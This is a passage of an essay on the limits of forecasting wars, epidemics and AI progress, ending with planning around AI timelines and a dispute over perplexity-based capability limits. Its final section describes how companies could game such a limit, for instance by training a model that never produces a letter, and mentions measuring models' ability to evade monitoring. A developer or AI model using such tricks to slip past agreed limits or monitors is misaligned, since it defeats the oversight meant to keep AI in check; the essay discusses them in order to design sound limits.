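*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) instead concludes from the gaps between conflicts that the world wars were historically unique. If so, they may not belong in the class, and Clauset's 43% is probably too high.

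Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust death tolls for population. The Antonine plague, which began in AD 165, killed about 7.5 million people. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) calculates that the same share of today's population would be about 283 million. Clauset objects to such adjustments for war because they imply that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent.

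The base rate for epidemics also changes over time. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold. At the rate around 1918, an epidemic as intense as that year's flu would occur about once every 91 years. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, it would occur once every 400 years, or once every 127 years if diseases emerged three times as often.

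Forecasters can rely less on counting past cases if they model the process that produces an event. *Global health 2050* describes researchers who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics, starting from the first human infections. A similar simulation of an invention would need a model of how people come up with ideas, and researchers understand that much less well than how a virus spreads.

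The reference-class argument therefore identifies a difference of degree between technology and wars or pandemics. It is strongest for milestones unlike anything people have done before. Even then, the difficulty is that old cases may no longer be relevant, as with past work on the Millennium Problems, which only humans had done. Epidemiologists had the same difficulty when they decided what to do about epidemics after 1945.

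### Wars and epidemics have no typical size

Forecasters can know how often wars start and still have little idea how large the next one will be. Clauset finds that a new war between states has begun about every 1.9 years, and that this rate seems not to have changed. But half of these wars killed fewer than about 8,000 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In the simplest version, the chance that an event is at least as large as *x* is proportional to

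1/*x*ᵃ,

where *a* is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the more common very large events are. Clauset's estimate for wars between states is 0.53, so wars at least ten times as large are only about 10⁰·⁵³, or 3.4, times rarer.

Several other studies have estimated the exponent. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) used three databases of conflicts. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compared whole wars with individual attacks and battles within a war. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the 72 epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb had collected. Some of these papers give the exponent for a related curve, which is larger by 1, so the table converts all the exponents to the same scale.

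| Events | Study | Tail exponent | How much rarer events at least ten times as large are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Conflicts in three databases | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.54 to 0.64 | 3.5 to 4.4 times |
| Attacks and battles within one war | *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* | about 1.5 | about 32 times |
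| Epidemics since 429 BC | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| The same epidemics, with a lower size threshold | Corral | 0.34 | 2.2 times |
| Epidemics 1600–1945, by yearly deaths as a share of world population | Marani and colleagues | 0.71 | 5.1 times |

An exponent below 1 makes the average nearly useless. Suppose 1,000 wars each kill at least 10,000 people, and the exponent is 0.53. About 705 will kill fewer than 100,000 each, or at most 71 million in total. About 26 will kill more than 10 million each, or at least 260 million in total. A historian who had recorded only the first few dozen wars might have seen none of the 26 largest, and the average would jump when one occurred. In the formula, the average is infinite because each larger class of war adds more deaths than the one before.

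If the exponent is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but estimates of it still fluctuate a lot. An army can therefore make some use of the average number of deaths per attack in a continuing war, but very little use of the average number of deaths per war.

The true average can't be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb adjusted for this limit and estimated an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million in their raw data. But the estimate depends heavily on the method of adjustment. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, tried several adjustments that can't be distinguished using the existing data. They differ only in the probability they assign to epidemics larger than nearly all those on record. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, the estimated average ranged from 2.7 million to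 30 million deaths.

Corral's earlier reanalysis also found that another common curve, the log-normal, fits the epidemics at least as well and has a finite average, so epidemics may not follow the formula above. But too few very large epidemics are on record to estimate the average reliably under either curve.

These huge differences in size come from growth that compounds. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that small differences in an epidemic's growth rate can lead to enormous differences in its death toll. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* finds that most large wars also became large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each further year of a war, there is about a 10% chance that deaths will roughly double and a 1% chance that they will rise at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tend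 to calm down, but wars between states, whatever their size, are as likely to escalate further as to subside.

Technology costs are much more predictable than war deaths. A 17-year forecast of solar panel costs could easily have been wrong by a factor of 2.8 in either direction, whereas most of the death tolls simulated for a civil war in a large country ranged from 1,000 to 1 million. But the effects of inventions may be as uneven as those of wars, since most patents earn little and a few earn fortunes. On this comparison, technology is more predictable than war only in performance trends such as cost.

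### Secrets between states and secrets in laboratories

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the start of a war is unpredictable for a reason that doesn't apply to storms or diseases. He begins with a puzzle from another political scientist, James Fearon. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end would both do better to accept that result without fighting. One explanation of why governments sometimes fight anyway is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff.

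Gartzke compares bargaining between governments to poker. If every player could see all the cards, nobody would bet against a stronger hand. Governments likewise adjust their demands to whatever they know about each other, so any settlement already reflects those facts. War breaks out when one side misjudges what the other will accept, and nobody with the same information could have predicted the mistake.

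Gartzke illustrates the argument with two states that are dividing $100:

1. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything.
2. War would cost state A $20. It would cost state B anywhere from $0 to $50, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows the amount.
3. A's best choice is to demand $65, which leaves B with $35.
4. B expects to get $50 from a war, minus its own cost. It will therefore fight if its cost is below $15, and the chance of that is 30%.

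The original article put the chance of war in such cases at 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) corrected this in *Testing War in the Error Term*, because A should also allow for its own losses when it decides how much to demand. If B's cost could be at most $25, the chance of war would be 10%. Researchers can't measure these costs well in real crises, so the theory implies a limit on predicting war but can't be used to calculate how severe that limit is. An ideal forecaster with no inside information should expect a Brier score of 0.21 if the chance of war is 30%, and 0.09 if it is 10%.

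Gartzke expected researchers to get better at predicting crises but not at predicting which crises would become wars. Conflict models have been better at finding places at risk than at timing outbreaks, which fits this expectation. But this is weak support, because the models could show the same pattern if they rely on data that change slowly.

The limit applies only to people without the secret information. Gartzke accepts that researchers who had it might be able to predict war. But governments have strong reasons to keep their secrets. Lindsey (2018) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that a badly informed enemy may choose the wrong strategy. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* finds that states can gain by keeping rivals uncertain about their strength, even though this makes war possible. A virus cannot deliberately conceal information, but governments sometimes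 hide outbreaks, as China did with SARS in early 2003.

Laboratories have secrets too. German physicists held in England in August 1945 at first refused to believe that the US had built an atomic bomb. AI companies test models for months before announcing them, and OpenAI's o3 announcement overturned many forecasts overnight. But laboratory secrecy is less of an obstacle to forecasting than military secrecy. A company usually wants to publicise a success, so the secret doesn't last long. And a promising line of research stays promising when everyone knows about it, whereas a state that can see it would lose a war will usually make concessions instead, so wars with predictable outcomes are usually avoided. However, until an experiment has worked, even the people in the laboratory may not know whether it will.

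### Could anyone know enough to predict what AI will do?

As AI forecasters approached the accuracy of the best humans in 2026, people began to argue about how much room was left for improvement. Daniel Reeves thinks there may be little. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues.

Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.13 Brier points on mostly geopolitical questions, while the markets in the sports study beat it by only 0.04. He sees about a 70% chance that AI will become far better than top humans at forecasting, but even then he expects limited gains. If an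 event happens after a market gave it a 50% chance, he estimates that the best possible AI would typically have given it 54% to 62%.

But Alexander suggests that some technology questions could be an exception, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI well enough would know whether current methods will keep improving, and someone who understood economics well enough would know whether cheap AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. He thinks a person who understood both would have almost no uncertainty left, apart from accidents such as an asteroid strike.

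He is right that this question depends on facts that are more stable than those behind many wars and epidemics. What a given method can learn from a set of data doesn't change from day to day. A new disease, by contrast, may depend on one contact between a farmer and an infected animal. In Sarajevo in 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near the man who shot him. Understanding politics in general wouldn't have helped anyone predict that. The distant deadline also helps, because a forecaster who is sure that AI will take most jobs in the 2030s doesn't need to know the year.

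The example has two problems. Part of the uncertainty about jobs is political, because governments could tax AI, restrict it or reserve jobs for people, and a war could cut off the supply of chips. A perfect understanding of AI might also require discoveries that nobody has made. To know whether the next important method is within easy reach, a forecaster might have to work out what it is, which Popper said nobody could do in advance. Alexander's claim is about an ideal forecaster, but much of the uncertainty cannot be reduced by anyone working with today's knowledge.

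### Which questions have a limit

The arguments support different limits for different kinds of question:

| Subject | Question | Limit in principle | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Which states are at risk of war? | Weak | Most causes of risk are visible and change slowly |
| Armed conflict | When will a war start? | Strong for outsiders | Governments hide what decides it |
| Armed conflict | How many people will it kill? | Strong | Fighting can escalate in any year |
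| Epidemics | When will a new disease emerge? | Strong | It can depend on a single infection |
| Epidemics | How many people will it kill? | Strong | Small differences in growth compound, and people change their behaviour |
| Technology | What will an existing technology cost in ten years? | Moderate | Shocks to the trend accumulate |
| Technology | When will someone solve a stated problem? | Moderate to strong | The solution may need an idea that nobody has had |
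| Technology | What will people invent that nobody has yet imagined? | Complete | Describing the invention requires the idea |
| Technology | How will it affect jobs or revenue? | Varies | It depends partly on political and commercial decisions |

Of the three, only technology has a complete limit on forecasting, but forecasters never meet it in a tournament, because nobody can write a question about an invention no one has thought of yet. The questions they got most wrong were about problems already stated, such as when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. Those problems had been public for decades, and Hassabis came close to the right date. His estimate may have been lucky, but neither Popper's argument nor the lack of a reference class explains why so many others were so far off.

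## Have forecasters only had less practice with technology?

Forecasters may have underestimated AI because they learned to forecast on subjects that change more slowly. This probably explains part of their poor record, since most of their errors have been underestimates. But AI researchers, who had never trained on such subjects, also expected AI to improve at mathematics far more slowly than it did. So did AI forecasting systems that rival the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

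### What practice could explain

Superforecasters earned that title by forecasting questions that mostly closed within a year, and on such questions, expecting little change usually makes forecasts more accurate. Nuño Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that short-range forecasters learn that "things will change more slowly than you think". This may be bad advice over longer periods. Forecasters may also not know where an intuition came from, so they can't tell when to stop trusting it.

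Scoring reinforces the habit, because a forecast of 0% scores better than a realistic 2% until the event happens. In Sempere's example, a great catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, so someone who always says 0% would win a ten-year tournament about 82% of the time.

Sempere describes other obstacles too. Long-range questions take years to resolve, so forecasters get few chances to learn from their mistakes. Most forecasters are hobbyists who spend little time on each question. Many of the ideas are vague. For example, Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI. More practice could correct bad habits, but it can't supply an idea that nobody has had, and forecasters may never have thought of the right possibility. Most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models, for instance.

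If lack of practice is the main problem, we should expect three things:

- Forecasters will mostly expect too little change.
- People who know the technology well will forecast it better.
- Forecasts will improve as forecasters see more results.

### Usually too slow

Forecasts of AI since 2021 have mostly been too low, as the practice explanation implies. But some specialists in AI forecasting have overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario they had helped to write, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. These figures overstate their error because, as Todd points out, the scenario described what its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

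The 2022 tournament is harder to reconcile with the practice explanation. The superforecasters hugely overestimated carbon capture, which a habit of expecting no change would have prevented. They did expect less progress than the experts on both AI and climate technology, so their training may explain why they are more cautious than experts. But it can't explain why they underestimated progress in AI while overestimating carbon capture.

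Early results also make forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of technology more than they do, because some of the forecasts that overestimated it have not reached their deadlines yet.

### Does expertise matter more in AI?

In politics, experts have had no clear advantage over good generalists. AI might be different for several reasons. Most educated people have followed politics for years, so generalists start with a reasonable understanding of it, but few people followed AI before ChatGPT. Political events also often have past cases that anyone can look up, whereas many AI questions are about systems that nobody has built yet, so a forecaster needs technical knowledge to judge what is possible. One superforecaster in the 2022 tournament recalled that many colleagues thought recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

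On the other hand, AI's effect on jobs or security also depends on law, economics and international conflict, and AI researchers aren't experts in those. People who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to go into the field, so researchers' optimism may come from this selection rather than from their knowledge.

The evidence is mixed. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament. In July 2026 Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI experts, including many people worried about AI safety, had forecast AI better than superforecasters. But the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by 2030. And the AI researchers whose median date for such a solution was about 2054 had all published at leading conferences, so knowing how to build AI systems evidently doesn't make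 someone good at predicting them.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave a much higher answer than either group. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he puts the chance at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was Demis Hassabis' remark that Google DeepMind might be about 18 months from a solution, and Mayland was surprised that other panellists hadn't given it more weight. He had to find the remark and judge how seriously to take Hassabis, which didn't require him to be a mathematician. He could have learned those skills on political questions.

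Yet Mayland gave only a 2% chance for the end of 2027, because he had found the Clay Institute's two-year wait in the rules. AI solved its first Millennium Problem in September 2026, so the institute can't accept the solution before late 2028. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had received a prize for the new solutions by early December 2026. If the organisers apply the rule strictly, the 2027 question will resolve "no" and Mayland's 2% will earn a nearly perfect Brier score. Tournaments reward forecasters for checking the rules, but anyone who read the 2% as the chance that AI would solve the problem by then would have been badly misled.

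Superforecasters can also be experts on a subject, and in one such case they expected faster change than the other experts or the public did. In a survey published in February 2026, the LEAP panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI had roughly drawn level with superforecasters by July 2026, so their date will probably be the closest. Several of them had expected an early AI win because they knew the test's weaknesses, such as its many questions about weather, sport and finance.

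Another question from the panel will test whether superforecasters' caution helps when technology meets practical obstacles. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expects 7.3% in 2027, which would mean the share tripling every year. Mayland expects 2.2%, which would mean it doubling every year, because companies have to build the cars and win approval city by city.

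### Did forecasts improve?

Forecasts of benchmark scores improved between 2021 and 2025. Progress here is measured by the logarithm of the odds of solving a problem. In 2021, forecasters expected only about 25% of the progress that AI made on MATH over the next year. In the AI Digest survey at the end of 2024, the median forecasts predicted 52% of the actual progress on Cybench, 73% on OSWorld and 96% on FrontierMath, but about twice the actual progress on SWE-Bench Verified.

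Todd also says his forecasts became more accurate with experience, and that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes behind his early ones.

But progress then sped up again. The LEAP experts expected time horizons to rise by a certain number of doublings by the end of 2026, and METR had measured nearly 90% of that number by 8 May.

Forecasters also raised their estimates for the Millennium Problems as they tried to catch up with AI progress. The panel's 20% chance by 2030, given in mid-2025, implies about 4% a year. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that by early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. With about half the year left, this implies roughly 10% a year. The comparison is rough because the forecasters and the rules were different, but it suggests that expectations had more than doubled in a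 year. The first solution came about two months later.

Forecasters did not catch up after that either. When Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was still around 2035, down from the 2040s in July, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz cautions that many users rarely update their forecasts, so the site's active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat sooner.

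Within a week of the Riemann proof, traders raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, another of the Millennium Problems, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but calls the jump an overreaction. People may therefore learn from a surprise that they were wrong without learning how much to change their forecasts.

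### AI forecasters as a natural experiment

AI forecasting systems can research a question in minutes and forecast on any subject, so they help separate general forecasting skill from a human forecaster's habits and limited time. If skill alone were enough to forecast AI, systems as good as the best humans on other questions should also have forecast it well.

They became that good very quickly. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of AI systems competes against a team of professional forecasters. The table shows the AI team's average score per question, where a score below zero means the professionals were more accurate.

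| Tournament | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Anyone extending the trend from the first four tournaments would have expected the gap to stay wide. Metaculus reports that individual professionals were still ahead in 2026, when nine of the ten beat every single AI system on the shared questions.

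On ForecastBench, the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, also points out in *Not So Fast* that an AI system can do well on the questions taken from prediction markets by copying the market. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices.

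Open contests avoid some of these problems. In the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answer the same questions, an AI system came third in spring 2026. Metaculus users then gave only a 15% chance that one would win the summer contest. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held first place and four other places in the top ten on 20 August. He works with the company whose system came third in spring. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

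Yet these systems were no better than people at forecasting AI. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there. One miss at 5% proves little, but an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces suggests a deeper problem. Asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even the Metaculus date of 2035 would imply about 0.8%, if a proof was equally likely to come at any time. When Claude reviewed its answer, it said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a hint that something had already happened.

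### Why skill did not carry over

De Neufville argues that AI's main advantage over human forecasters is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases. One system, for example, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. This helps when the past is a good guide, but searching the record of human mathematicians more thoroughly doesn't make that record any more relevant to AI.

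Some AI systems have also been told to favor the status quo, as human forecasters do. In its standard prompt for yes-or-no questions, Metaculus tells the systems it runs itself to remember that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The prompt has stayed much the same since 2024. This advice suits most Metaculus questions, but it might lead a model to underestimate AI progress. Companies write their own instructions for their systems, so the Metaculus prompt can't explain every system's forecasts.

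AI forecasters therefore don't provide independent evidence that the future of AI was hard to foresee. They learned from what people had written, and sometimes copied people's probabilities or followed their advice.

Forecasters' habits don't explain all of the miss, though, because the decisive events came later or happened in private. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on the problem for almost a year with AI help and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI heard rumours of a solution on 1 September, set an unreleased model to work, and had its own solution 88 hours after launching the first agents. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 agents took part, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. An outsider forecasting in June could not have known how good the unreleased model would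 be, or that a rumour would prompt a company to spend so much on the problem.

But outsiders could have given more than 5%. Hassabis' remark was public, and AI was already improving quickly at mathematics. Todd says he gave a low probability partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This was a mistaken belief about AI rather than a general habit of expecting little change. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

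### One miss or many?

Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is an anomaly. One argument for their view is that the outcomes of AI questions share a cause, which is how fast the underlying models improve.

The number of questions can therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If the errors on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then the questions carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

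*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about 3. Adding questions hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would give only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

If a forecaster's median estimates for 40 questions are perfectly calibrated, each result has an even chance of being above or below its median. If the results are independent, the chance that at least 30 will be above their medians is about 0.1%. If the results have a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is roughly one in five, so the correlation doesn't need to be high to matter. A forecaster who was too low on 30 of 40 AI questions in one year may therefore have made one unlucky misjudgement.

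This defence is weaker when the misses continue for several years. Forecasters see each year how fast AI has been improving and can start again from the new level. If they do this well, the next year's results should be as likely to fall below their forecasts as above them. Forecasts were mostly too low for the year to mid-2022, for 2023, for 2025 and so far for 2026. If forecasts for each period were equally likely to be too low or too high, all four would be too low about 6% of the time. This suggests more than bad luck, but four periods aren't many, and people may write more about the years when AI surprised them.

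Longer-range forecasts add less evidence than they seem to. A forecast made in 2022 about 2025 is exposed to some of the same surprises as one made in 2022 about 2023. If both fail, counting them as independent failures would repeat the mistake of counting 40 related questions as 40 independent ones.

### How to tell lack of practice from an intrinsic limit

If forecasters are predictably too slow, they can improve by expecting more progress, so that part of the error isn't irreducible. An intrinsic limit would instead leave even the best-prepared forecasters with large errors in both directions. Several tests could help to separate the two:

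| Test | Expected result if forecasters lack practice | Expected result if the limit is intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Train a random half of a group of superforecasters on past technology questions | The trained half forecasts AI better | Both halves do about equally well |
| Follow experienced AI forecasters for several more years | Their errors shrink and stop being mostly on one side | Their errors stay large, on both sides |
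| Remove the advice about the status quo from an AI system's instructions | Its forecasts of AI become more accurate | Its forecasts change but don't become more accurate |

The Good Judgment Project showed that researchers can randomly assign training to forecasters, and that even an hour of it can help. A research group could easily run the test of instructions on AI systems by giving the same model both versions of the prompt.

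Both kinds of test would need new questions, because people and models may already know the answers to old ones. They would also have to cover several years and several technologies. If AI progress sped up during a one-year test, any change that made forecasters expect more progress would look like an improvement. Including slow technologies such as carbon capture would show whether the forecasters had learned to recognise fast progress or only to expect it everywhere.

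A further comparison could show how much secrecy matters. Companies could ask staff who have used unreleased models to forecast the same questions as equally skilled outsiders, and keep the answers sealed until the outcomes were known. If the insiders did much better, earlier access to information about the models would help outsiders more than practice would. If the insiders did no better, the research itself would be hard to predict.

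## What does this imply for planning around advanced AI?

Planners will find published dates about 20 years apart for when AI will match skilled professionals. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

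Panellists gave those years assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The implied chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%, and the chance by 2039 is about 20%.

Some forecasters expect it much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, so differing definitions don't explain why their forecast is earlier.

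### How far to trust the dates

Neither group's forecasting record is good enough to justify planning around the date it predicts. Researchers' long-range forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were decades too late, and the panel answered its survey months before that error became clear. Short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament also didn't show whose long-range views to trust.

The shorter forecasts have changed a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Part of the change was a judgement call by Kokotajlo, who now assumed that this would take an 80% time horizon of one year instead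 of three. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would be.

The biggest reason for the November forecast was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance under their most aggressive model. They were right to revise the forecast in light of new evidence, but a ten-year programme can't rely on a forecast date that moves this much.

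Planners still shouldn't dismiss the short forecasts. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate recent forecasts, although progress has been somewhat slower than in its scenario. Suppose a planner thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the short forecasts are right, and takes them to imply a 50% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028. If they are wrong, the planner puts the chance at 2%. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 12%. Ten of those percentage points come from the short forecasts, even though the planner thinks they are probably wrong.

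### When to start

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build. The median forecast for the capability it guards against is 2034, with an 80% interval of 2029 to 2046, which leaves a 10% chance that the capability arrives before 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2046. The table is calculated as if the risk were spread evenly between 2029 and 2034.

| Work starts | Safeguard ready | Chance of being ready in time |
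|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2029 | 90% |
| 2027 | 2031 | 74% |
| 2028 | 2032 | 66% |
| 2030 | 2034 | 50% |

Someone who plans around the median forecast would start in 2030 and have only an even chance of finishing in time. A 90% chance required starting in 2025, because the early end of the forecast interval sets the start date. If forecasters moved the late end from 2046 to 2066, that date wouldn't change, but if they moved the early end from 2029 to 2032, work could start in 2028.

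A planner who starts in 2027 is too late to have a 90% chance of getting the safeguard ready in time if it takes four years to build, but could regain that chance by finding a way to build it in two.

Starting early enough to have a 90% chance of being ready isn't worthwhile for every safeguard. In this example, each year of delay after 2025 lowers the chance of being ready by eight percentage points. Starting a year earlier is therefore worthwhile if the harm from being unprepared would be more than about 12 times the added expense. That would easily be true for a safeguard against engineered pandemics, but it might not be for one against a rise in spam.

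### Commitments triggered by capability

Planners can rely less on dates by committing in advance to act when AI reaches a measured level of capability. Anthropic first published its policy of tying safeguards to capability in 2023, and didn't need to know which year a model would reach the threshold for stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it released its model Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic acted before it was sure that the model had reached the threshold, which makes sense when tests are imprecise.

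A company that binds itself in this way may fall behind rivals that don't. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

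Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't.

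### The dispute over perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. If it gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

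Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques used to build AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from this one process. Perplexity has also kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he had three objections to basing a limit on it.

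**A limit on loss misses the later stage of training.** After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

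**Companies could easily cheat on a perplexity limit.** They could change the training so that perplexity looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

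It would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage of training is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, AI could quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit. They also think later training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman researchers. They still support a limit, because even a temporary delay would give people more time and companies could improve the rules later.

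The two companies disagree, but both would track more than perplexity. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan wants to track three more things: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But these are hard to measure too. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice the historical rate, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If companies agreed to stop at double the historical rate, nobody could tell from that estimate whether Anthropic had already passed the limit.

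### Plans that work for many dates

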